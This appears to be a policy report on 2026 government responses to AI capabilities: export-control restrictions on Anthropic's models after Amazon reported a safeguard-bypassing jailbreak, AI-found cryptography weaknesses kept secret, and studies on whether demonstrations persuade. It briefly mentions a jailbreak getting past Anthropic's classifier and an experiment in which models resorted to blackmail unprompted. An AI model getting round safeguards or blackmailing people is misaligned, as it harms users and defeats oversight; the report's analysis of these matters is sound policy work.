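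The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question. If a small model already on sale can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 does not stop an attacker from doing it. Officials could still reasonably have worried that someone who had got past the safeguards once would soon find a more serious way around them. That worry would justify urgent tests, and perhaps a short pause, more easily than a restriction on all foreigners.

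### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on export controls, the rules that limit what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can privately notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department often sends such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Under the same rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, so the letter could cover a Canadian engineer working for Anthropic in California.

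The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in a fixed group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet its restrictions applied to people from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but called a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

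More basically, it is unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that an export inside the United States requires a "release" of technology, such as handing over a program's source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the model itself. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

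Under the rules, giving a foreigner the finished version of a program inside the United States doesn't count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. That weakens a similar argument the department could make, that access to a model gives away some of the technology because foreign companies can use the model's answers to train a copy.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had taken part in a formal review of the decision in advance and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

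### How the models came back

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Approved organisations | Everyone |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign nationals' access; Anthropic switches the model off for everyone | Same |
| 26 June | Organisations on an approved list, and Anthropic's foreign staff | Still off |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
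| 1 July | Access restored | Access restored |

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This order is understandable because officials could approve Mythos 5's users by name, while Fable 5 was for anyone. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick said Anthropic had made "significant progress", and he reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

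Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for forbidden requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which blocked something that cheaper models would still do.

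Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff and computing power to government tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first of these. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale in May, the June dispute might have ended in a day.

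### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the government, could use it at first. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own threshold for serious risk. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier.

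OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of approval becoming "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who was writing a bill on AI, objected more bluntly in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026): "No law. No process. No oversight." The voluntary system in the June order was not ready, so the administration was asking OpenAI, which had just seen a competitor lose its two best models, for something stricter than the order described. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials lifted the limit at the end of June.

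### How much of this Mythos caused

The bank meetings have the clearest link to Mythos. Bessent and Powell called theirs to discuss the model, and officials in Canada and Britain responded in much the same way, although they had no feud with Anthropic and answered to different voters.

The June order's origins are harder to trace. One source told Axios (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*) that officials had been working on a testing framework before Mythos appeared. Under that framework, the Pentagon would have tested models that federal, state and local governments use, whereas the order covers models that companies have not released to anybody. The source's remark shows that some officials were already interested in testing, but not that they had planned this order. CAISI's agreements have a longer history, since it had been testing models for years and the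 administration's July 2025 AI plan had already given it a larger role.

The content of the order suggests fairly strongly that Mythos prompted it. The order concerns software flaws, hacking tests and early access for trusted defenders, much as Project Glasswing did. Hassett named Mythos when he described the work. Even Sacks, who did not want such an order, said that Amodei had come to Washington in April with what he called a cyber weapon and "spiked the cortisol level". Without Mythos, the administration might have produced some testing policy in 2026, but probably later and with less attention to hacking.

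Private briefings may have influenced this order more than Anthropic's public announcement did. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that officials became interested in tighter controls after large companies with early access warned them about critical infrastructure. Those companies had used the model on their own software, so they were more credible than the developer.

The letter of 12 June had a different immediate cause, Amazon's report, which demonstrated a failed safeguard in a product already on sale. The report led to the quickest government action in any of these cases. The April warning probably made officials easier to alarm. The quarrel with the Pentagon may explain why they were so severe, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5, which hacked about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview, since the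 spring without receiving such an order. But two weeks after the letter, the administration restricted OpenAI too, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason for the order.

### The overreaction objection

The June restrictions are an uncomfortable success for people who want governments to respond to demonstrations. Officials believed the danger was real and acted within days, but they shut down a model over a weakness that other models shared, and they used a law written for a different purpose.

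Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect this to happen again if officials still have no tests ready when the next frightening model appears. Officials will then react to whatever they happen to hear about, while dangers that companies conceal go unregulated. Civilian agencies also lack the staff to respond, so the job tends to fall to intelligence agencies, which prefer secrecy and have little experience regulating domestic businesses.

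The plan already included secrecy in June. The NSA's test is classified, so a developer's own researchers may not know which scores would put their model under review. Görgen contrasts this with the FDA, which is open to public comment and to challenge in court. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because companies could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them, but officials could still publish the threshold, the results and the reasons for a decision.

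The most serious worry is that companies will stop coming forward. If a developer found that its next model could help design a biological weapon, and no law required it to tell the government, its executives might remember what happened in June and say nothing. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company that reports the ability faces a 40% chance of a 20-day suspension, an expected loss of 8 days. If it stays quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone else finds out and a 60-day suspension follows, an expected loss of 6 days, so the company does better by staying quiet. If outside testers doubled the chance of discovery, the expected loss from staying quiet would rise to 12 days, and reporting would be the better choice. Reporting would also be better if a predictable process cut the chance of suspension after a report to 10%, because the expected loss from reporting would fall to 2 days.

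Companies' behavior after June supports only part of this worry. Anthropic offered the government more access than before, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that its planned share sale faced the risk of officials switching off its models. Leicht argues in *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, that no sane developer would now release a frontier model without asking first. The restrictions may therefore have made companies more open about models they are about to sell, since they can't hide those for long. But companies are still tempted to keep quiet about abilities that exist only internally.

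After Anthropic's preview in April, the company was given a meeting at the White House and its relations with the administration began to improve. The punishment came later, after it released a product and another company reported a fault. An executive who studied the episode closely might conclude that previewing a model is safer than selling it, but most would probably conclude only that attracting Washington's attention is dangerous.

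#### Was a mild order better than none?

Frazier and Rozenshtein had answered part of this objection in May, when the order seemed to have been abandoned. They thought the order was about as gentle as a government response could be. Cancelling it, they argued, would not keep officials out of AI, because officials were already getting access to models through private arrangements with no fixed rules. And if a public model later began breaking into computers on a large scale, the White House would have to invent a response under enormous political pressure. They preferred rules that people could debate calmly beforehand.

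They admitted that the order had drawbacks. A company that takes part may release its model later than one that doesn't, and officials who help choose the trusted partners can favour some businesses over others. They also doubted whether CAISI had enough staff to give every model a 90-day review, because developers had recently released six in three months.

The June crackdown came ten days after Trump signed the order, but it looks much more like what Frazier and Rozenshtein feared would happen without an order than like a fair trial of one. The agencies had until 1 August to build the voluntary system, so in June there was still no agreed test or procedure to use. The crackdown does count against the idea that a mild order would restrain anybody by itself. Lutnick could ignore the order's approach because it took away none of his powers, and only Congress could have taken them away.

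Anthropic took a similar view when the government blocked its models. It said the government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company had asked for regulation for years, and the first time the government blocked its models, it did so in a letter that gave no reasons.

### What remains in December 2026

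The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI are no longer in force. Lutnick withdrew the first, a licence requirement imposed by letter, a week after the customer sued and before any court had ruled on the legal theory behind it. He or a successor could therefore send a similar letter about another model.

The June order is still the main formal result of the spring. Its voluntary system became harder to judge when the deadline arrived because, according to Leicht, the administration declined to publish the framework. Outsiders don't know what score makes a model "covered" or how officials choose the trusted partners. CAISI, which Leicht says had seemed near its end, has kept a role that looked doubtful in May. Its agreements with developers, like Anthropic's promises of early access, depend on the companies' consent. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would replace these arrangements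 with a law.

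## The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026: a warning without a demonstration

After the restrictions of June, AI companies had some reason to keep quiet about dangerous abilities of models they had not released. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). By their account, they promptly told the US government, and the NSA issued a warning on 2 December.

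The public saw no evidence. The companies did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods, or the dates of the discoveries. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla could confirm within weeks that the flaws in its browser were real. This time outsiders had to rely on statements from the companies and the governments that knew the details.

### What the models found

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secrets and check each other's identity. Each person has a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which anyone can see. Other people use the public key to encrypt messages that only the private key can decrypt, or to check signatures that only the private key could have made.

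This works because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the two most common systems, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. The other is elliptic-curve cryptography, where the private key is a number and the public key is the point you reach by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. On a 256-bit curve, the usual size, the best publicly known attack needs about 2^128 steps to recover the private key from the public one.

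A large enough quantum computer could reverse both calculations, but nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The main new standards use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards in the United States, has been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024.

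Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Users have to move to a larger key or a different algorithm, because correcting the code cannot fix such a weakness. The move can mean replacing equipment as well as software.

The separate discoveries are some evidence that the problem is real, although the companies didn't say whether they had found the same weakness. The discoveries are also a reason to expect that somebody else will find it.

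### What officials said about the danger

The public could confuse these weaknesses with an unrelated result from 30 November, when Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that a new panel of independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, noted that the method needs far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

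The NSA issued its warning two days later and did not say whether it meant this result. This remained unclear until 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the warning and the result were unrelated.

| Date | Source | Size of the threat | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA press release | "Significant", together with quantum computing | Owners of national security systems should speed up the switch immediately |
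| 2 December | NSA and two other US agencies | Not "immediate and widespread" | Industry and government should upgrade quickly |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Not immediate | – |
| 3 December | NIST | No estimate | Organisations should speed up the switch "aggressively" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not immediate for the public | Everyone should follow the NSA's steps |

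These descriptions are compatible if you read their wording strictly. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency used the phrase "immediate and widespread" in their joint statement, which leaves room for a threat that is immediate but narrow, such as an attack only a rich government could afford. The companies' phrase "to the public" leaves similar room. A threat can also be significant without being immediate.

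Few people read press releases that way. In *What do we do with keys?*, the security developer Matthew Garrett (2026) listed three interpretations in circulation: "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" and "It depends". Futurism chose the first for its headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), although the article noted that no AI company had publicly announced such a breakthrough. Specialists interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to switch quickly.

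In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) suggested that officials wrote the urgent text for specialists and the reassuring one for the general public. If so, they should have expected each audience to see both texts.

Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's advice in a joint statement late on 2 December. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which also signed, was far less restrained. He wrote that Cloudflare had been briefed and that "it's a big deal", according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

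The British confirmation was the clearest official statement about the discovery itself. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NSA had briefed the centre and works closely with it, so this second opinion was not very independent.

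#### Bitcoin

Bitcoin owners use elliptic-curve signatures to prove that coins are theirs, so anyone who could compute an owner's private key could spend that owner's coins. On 3 December bitcoin's price fell almost 14% before recovering some of the loss (The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). In Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of that day's selling to the NSA's call. By 5 December bitcoin was below $41,000, about half its price on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

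The warning explains the sudden drop on 3 December much better than it explains the whole fall in Bitcoin's price. Bitcoin had already gone from roughly $82,000 in early November to about $59,000 before that drop, which was more than half of the fall. Rumours about broken encryption had been spreading for a week or two by then and may account for part of the earlier decline. Traders were also worried about interest rates.

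Some of the selling was probably sensible. A bank can order its staff to replace an algorithm, but bitcoin has no owner to give that order, and the bank Standard Chartered warned that this could slow bitcoin's upgrade. But holders could not judge their risk properly, because nobody with direct knowledge had told them whether bitcoin's algorithm was among those affected.

### Guessing the algorithm

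Specialists looked for clues in the technical guidance that the NSA published with its warning. In it, the NSA told operators to look for several algorithms, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda noted that the list included popular 256-bit curves, such as P-256, but not RSA. He also reasoned that AI companies were more likely to have found an attack that runs on ordinary computers than a new quantum method, which would be useless without a quantum computer. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

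The list is weaker evidence than it looks. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommended algorithms a decade earlier (summarised in int08h, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, 2026). Garrett added that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is unsafe. Matishak and Martin also noted in *Feds* (2026) that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

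Valsorda's better clue was that the NSA was now willing to accept hybrids, which combine a post-quantum algorithm with an older one. The agency had previously recommended against them. The change suggests the NSA was in a hurry, because hybrids are the most widely available replacement, but it doesn't show which older algorithm is at risk.

Reports from unnamed people followed. Bruce Schneier wrote on 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and reminded readers that cryptographers use the word differently from everybody else. They call an algorithm broken if it gives less protection than people believed, even if nobody could carry out an attack in practice.

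By 5 December there was a more specific rumour that a new method cuts the security of an elliptic-curve key from half its length in bits to a third. The mathematician John Cook (2026) examines it in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*. A 256-bit key would fall from 128 bits of security to about 85. Each bit doubles the work an attacker must do, so breaking the key would take roughly nine trillion times less work. Cook estimates that an attack would still cost around $100 million in energy, though his calculations ranged from $10 million to $1 billion.

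The rumour may be false, but it shows how every official description could be true at once. A government might spend $100 million to break the key that a large company uses to sign its software, but nobody would spend that much on an ordinary person's bank login. Attacks also tend to get cheaper as people improve them.

### Proof or secrecy

Publishing the method would have let cryptographers check it, but it would also have let capable attackers use it. The companies judged this too dangerous, which seems right while much of the internet relies on the affected algorithms. It is less clear whether they could have offered some evidence without revealing the method.

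Security researchers normally resolve this conflict by publishing the details of a flaw after allowing time for repairs. For the flaws Mythos found, Anthropic set a limit of 135 days. If the same limit applied from the date of the NSA's announcement, the method would become public on 16 April 2027, before the two companies expected to finish protecting even their own systems. An order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else.

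Unlike an ordinary software flaw, a weakness in encryption can't be fully fixed by an update, because the update can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. This is a strong reason to warn people early, because every month of delay lets adversaries record more. It is also a reason to keep the method secret for much longer than 135 days.

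#### A challenge that anyone could check

The easiest evidence to produce would be a public challenge. Outsiders would generate a public key on a small elliptic curve without anyone learning the private key, then ask the companies to find the private key. The answer would be a single number that anyone could verify quickly, and it would not reveal how the companies had found it.

If the rumour is correct and the outsiders choose a 180-bit curve, the old attack would take about 2^90 steps and the new one about 2^60. At Cook's middle estimate of $100 million for 2^85 steps, the old attack would cost $3.2 billion and the new one about $3. The real difference could be much smaller if the new method has large overheads, but a quick answer would still be very hard to fake.

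A challenge would fail if the attack worked only on particular standard curves, or if it needed something besides the public key, such as thousands of signatures from one device. Even a workable challenge would confirm which kind of algorithm is weak, so rivals would know where to look. That drawback already mattered less by 4 December, because Schneier and Valsorda had both pointed publicly at 256-bit curves. A determined attacker could read their posts, while a hospital's computer department would probably wait for an official answer.

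A more flexible option is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. A company could use one to show that it has a program for solving a certain problem in a certain number of steps. But Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that when Google used this technique to keep a quantum computing breakthrough secret and prevent misuse, the secrecy backfired.

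Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a related system that the company announced a month before the warning. The system lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Such a proof could help show that an AI found the weakness, which matters to people worried about what AI can do. But it wouldn't show the weakness is real, because the model's answer could be wrong.

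#### Referees

Before publishing its November lattice result, Anthropic shared it with the Cryptography Incident Review Group and the government for outside review. The group's public verdict calmed people down. The group could in principle also examine the secret findings and publicly report whether the attack works, which family of algorithms it affects, and roughly how much it would cost.

Instead, the people who knew most could not speak publicly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) wrote that, as he understood it, those who had seen the findings had promised secrecy, and anyone who broke the promise would lose access to the most important event of their career. Referees sworn to secrecy can reassure a government but not the public.

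Anthropic's decision to publish some results and keep others secret also gives outsiders a biased view of what AI can do. In July the company had published two other attacks found with Claude Mythos, one on the HAWK signature scheme and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher (Green 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*). If companies publish results that threaten nobody and withhold those that do, people who judge AI by the published work will underestimate it.

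The companies' actions partly make up for the missing proof. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A company looking only for publicity would be less likely to rush such an expensive job. They also confirmed their part in the discovery only after the Financial Times had reported it, which suggests they weren't just seeking publicity.

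### How cryptographers judged the handling

Soghoian mainly complained that NIST, which sets civilian standards, had said so little. Its one statement appeared late on 3 December, named no algorithm and was not linked from the agency's home page. In it, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, which apparently meant the public lattice papers. Soghoian could find nothing in the statement about the secret findings.

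That left the NSA as the most informative source, and many cryptographers distrust it because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asked whether the agency had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. Cook mentions similar speculation, prompted by the NSA's long preference for P-384. That preference is weak evidence, since a cautious agency would choose longer keys anyway, and only people with access to classified records can answer Soghoian's question. But asking for trust through a spy agency predictably invites such suspicion. With an independent referee, the suspicion would have remained but mattered less.

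Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, objected more to the public's reaction. He thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the change a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA surprised him and that he considered it "quite rare".

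Soghoian's most practical worry was that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline. He compared the task to the year 2000 repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. Better information would reduce this risk, because an administrator who knew that only 256-bit curves were weak could change those first and leave a working RSA system for later. Prince, however, advised people to assume that both were affected.

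### What followed

Officials could respond quickly because the remedy already existed. NIST's standards were two years old, Google had set itself a 2029 deadline in March, and the June order had directed federal agencies to speed up. Two days later, Vought (2026), the head of the White House budget office, sent agencies their instructions in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The change was therefore already under way, but the private reports clearly hastened it, since the NSA named the companies' discoveries as a reason for its warning.

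NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms but had not published it by 5 December. Google plans to make Chrome stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Certificate authorities are the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. The cryptocurrency networks Solana and Zcash are speeding up their own upgrades, according to *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning* (Stone, 2026).

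The companies also restricted themselves, which did not entirely fit their justification for the research. On 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Five days later OpenAI and Anthropic defended such testing as a way to give defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

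Both positions make sense if the aim is to let a few closely supervised researchers continue while everyone else stops. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and were adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures might delay a thief or a careless employee, but they would not stop a laboratory elsewhere from finding the same weakness with its own model, and that laboratory might not tell anyone.

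## Whether demonstrations change minds, and how they compare with accidents

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public to believe in a danger that outsiders could not inspect. A demonstration should be easier to believe because people can see what the AI does. But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that even a clear demonstration can fail to persuade a knowledgeable optimist.

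Suppose an AI does something alarming in front of an optimist. The optimist can study its code and training data, then say that of course it would behave this way under these conditions. Since nothing terrible or surprising has happened, the optimist sees no reason to worry more than before. Byrnes expects the same reply to future demonstrations, because a program always follows its own steps and somebody can always explain the result afterwards. He does not find this reassuring, since one could say the same of a human brain.

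The optimist's logic is sound but incomplete. Evidence should raise a person's estimate of a danger only if it was more likely to appear in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Someone who puts the chance that people will lose control of AI at 5% should keep that estimate after a successful demonstration if they thought it had a 90% chance of succeeding in both worlds. If they thought it had a 90% chance in the dangerous world but only 30% in the safe one, they should raise their estimate to about 14% (0.045 ÷ 0.33).

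However, people rarely write such numbers down beforehand. Even professional programmers are regularly surprised by algorithms they thought they understood, but a result often feels obvious once you know it. Someone who would have said 30% in March may sincerely believe in April that they would have said 90%. This is another reason to ask politicians in advance what a result would mean to them.

One sceptic who discussed the argument with Byrnes accepted his description of the optimist as fair. This person said they would not change their mind however many times researchers gave an AI a goal and it pursued that goal. They would change it if an AI trained only to predict text began single-mindedly pursuing goals. Anthropic's blackmail experiment partly meets this standard, because some models misbehaved without being given a goal, but the sceptic could reasonably ask for a less contrived example.

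Another participant defended the demand for demonstrations, arguing that if people could gain political power by warning of dangers without evidence, nothing would favour true warnings over false ones. Byrnes answered that some warnings are sound without a demonstration, and that people ought to check the arguments themselves. That is right in principle, but few legislators have time to check a technical argument about systems that don't exist yet. They can at least ask an independent specialist to examine a demonstration.

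### People doubt different things

Byrnes replies to the optimist that the demonstration was meant for someone else. An expert may learn nothing about algorithms from it and still be mistaken about how people and institutions will behave. Participants in the discussion sorted sceptics by what they doubt, roughly as follows.

| What the sceptic doubts | What might persuade them | What they can still say |
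|---|---|---|
| AI will become able enough to be dangerous | AI doing something difficult to a real target | It won't get much further |
| Able AI will misbehave | Misbehaviour that nobody asked for | A more intelligent AI would know better |
| People will lose control of it | A real loss of control | It was small, and people stopped it |

Many sceptics probably have more than one doubt, which limits what any single demonstration can do. Suppose there are three possible doubts, one of them about AI's ability, and that each is held independently by half of all officials. Seven in eight officials then have at least one doubt, but only one in eight doubts AI's ability alone. Even a perfect demonstration of ability would leave only one sceptic in seven with no doubts.

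However, officials can support a useful measure while they still have some doubts. David Sacks took the threat from Mythos seriously but still opposed the June executive order. More hacking demonstrations would not have settled that disagreement, because it was about what the government should do.

The doubt about losing control is the hardest to address. Byrnes gives the example of someone who believes nobody would be stupid enough to run an AI that would kill many people, or that managers or the government would stop anyone who tried. Only an event in which people really died would disprove that belief, and nobody can stage one. For the other two doubts, researchers can at least measure how many people a demonstration persuades.

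### A deepfake made as a warning

In April 2018, BuzzFeed published a video warning the public about deepfakes, and millions of people watched it. In the video, Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Halfway through, the screen split to show the comedian Jordan Peele imitating Obama's voice, while AI made Obama's face match Peele's.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University used the video in an experiment published in 2020. They randomly assigned 2,005 British people to watch one of three versions, two of which were short clips that left out the explanation. They then asked participants whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit", the insult in the video.

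| Version | Said yes | Didn't know | Said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with the explanation | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The explanation left fewer people unsure, but it did not reduce the share who were fooled. About one in six people who had watched Peele reveal the trick still said yes. The question asked whether Obama had "ever" said it, so some of them may have meant that he probably had in private.

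Vaccari and Chadwick also found that people who were unsure about the video trusted news on social media less. The clips' effect on trust through this uncertainty was tiny, and the study had no comparison group that watched no clip. The results provide little evidence about officials, because the study measured what people believed about a video, not whether it made them want a law.

#### When a warning makes people doubt the truth

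News coverage of deepfakes has mostly warned of their danger. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) asked whether such warnings could make people distrust genuine videos.

For their first experiment, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before using conventional medicine, and made a deepfake of the same speech. They showed each of 1,396 Americans one version, and half the viewers saw a written warning above it that computers could now make people appear to say things they never said. Viewers then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was fake.

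The warning raised that rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but the warning made viewers more suspicious of both videos without making them better at telling real from fake.

In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues picked it because the position was unusual for his party, and they included only people who knew his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the share who later said, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

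This matters even more if the danger is smaller than the warning suggests. A larger American experiment with 5,724 people found that deepfake videos were no more deceptive than other fake news, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. But both sets of experiments date from 2020, and deepfakes have become much more convincing since.

Better instruction may avoid the problem. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Unlike a vague warning, training can show people what to be suspicious of. Similarly, a briefing on AI hacking that only frightens officials could make them distrust harmless uses of AI as well as dangerous ones. The June restrictions on Anthropic looked somewhat like that kind of distrust.

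### Reading about AI, and using it

Sutskever's case for showing AI rests on the belief that essays do little to change minds and that seeing AI work does a great deal. Researchers have tested both claims, and the results weigh against them.

Short texts change people's answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

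Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In every group of the third experiment, people still considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. A developer who demonstrates a frightening capability probably doesn't need to worry much about distracting the public from other concerns. Distraction is a bigger concern in a legislature, because time spent on one bill isn't available for others.

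Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read a longer text, made up of excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. Their answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, which is very strong evidence of a change but doesn't measure its size.

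The drop in confidence in testing is less certain, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people became more worried about losing control of AI. If confidence in testing did fall, a demonstration meant to win support for government tests could reduce that support instead, because frightened readers may conclude that tests don't work.

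A live talk appears to have changed people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. The views of people who already knew the subject changed less, as Byrnes would expect. But an audience with a median starting estimate of 50% is hardly typical, and there was no comparison group that attended a different talk. The event also presented arguments rather than a demonstration of AI, and some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

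Using AI can make people less worried about it. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts. They asked a random half to use it on three office tasks: improving an email, judging two arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The rest did the same tasks without it. Those who used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

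They also became more supportive of government retraining programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expected to benefit from AI were thinking of others who might not. Seeing AI work made them want government action, but they wanted help for workers, not limits on the technology.

In a longer experiment, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 workers online and gave some of them an algorithm as a boss. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), working under the algorithm affected the workers' satisfaction and performance, but not their views on governments using AI in policing, welfare or education. Expert commentary on AI's benefits or risks did change those views, and the change was still visible days later.

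These findings are evidence against the broad claim that people must experience AI before they will take it seriously, but they are much weaker evidence against frightening demonstrations. The British volunteers used a 2023 chatbot to tidy up emails, and a program assigned the workers their tasks. Neither experience resembles watching a model empty a bank account. People may associate AI mostly with what they see it do, which would be helping in the case of an assistant and stealing in the case of such a demonstration.

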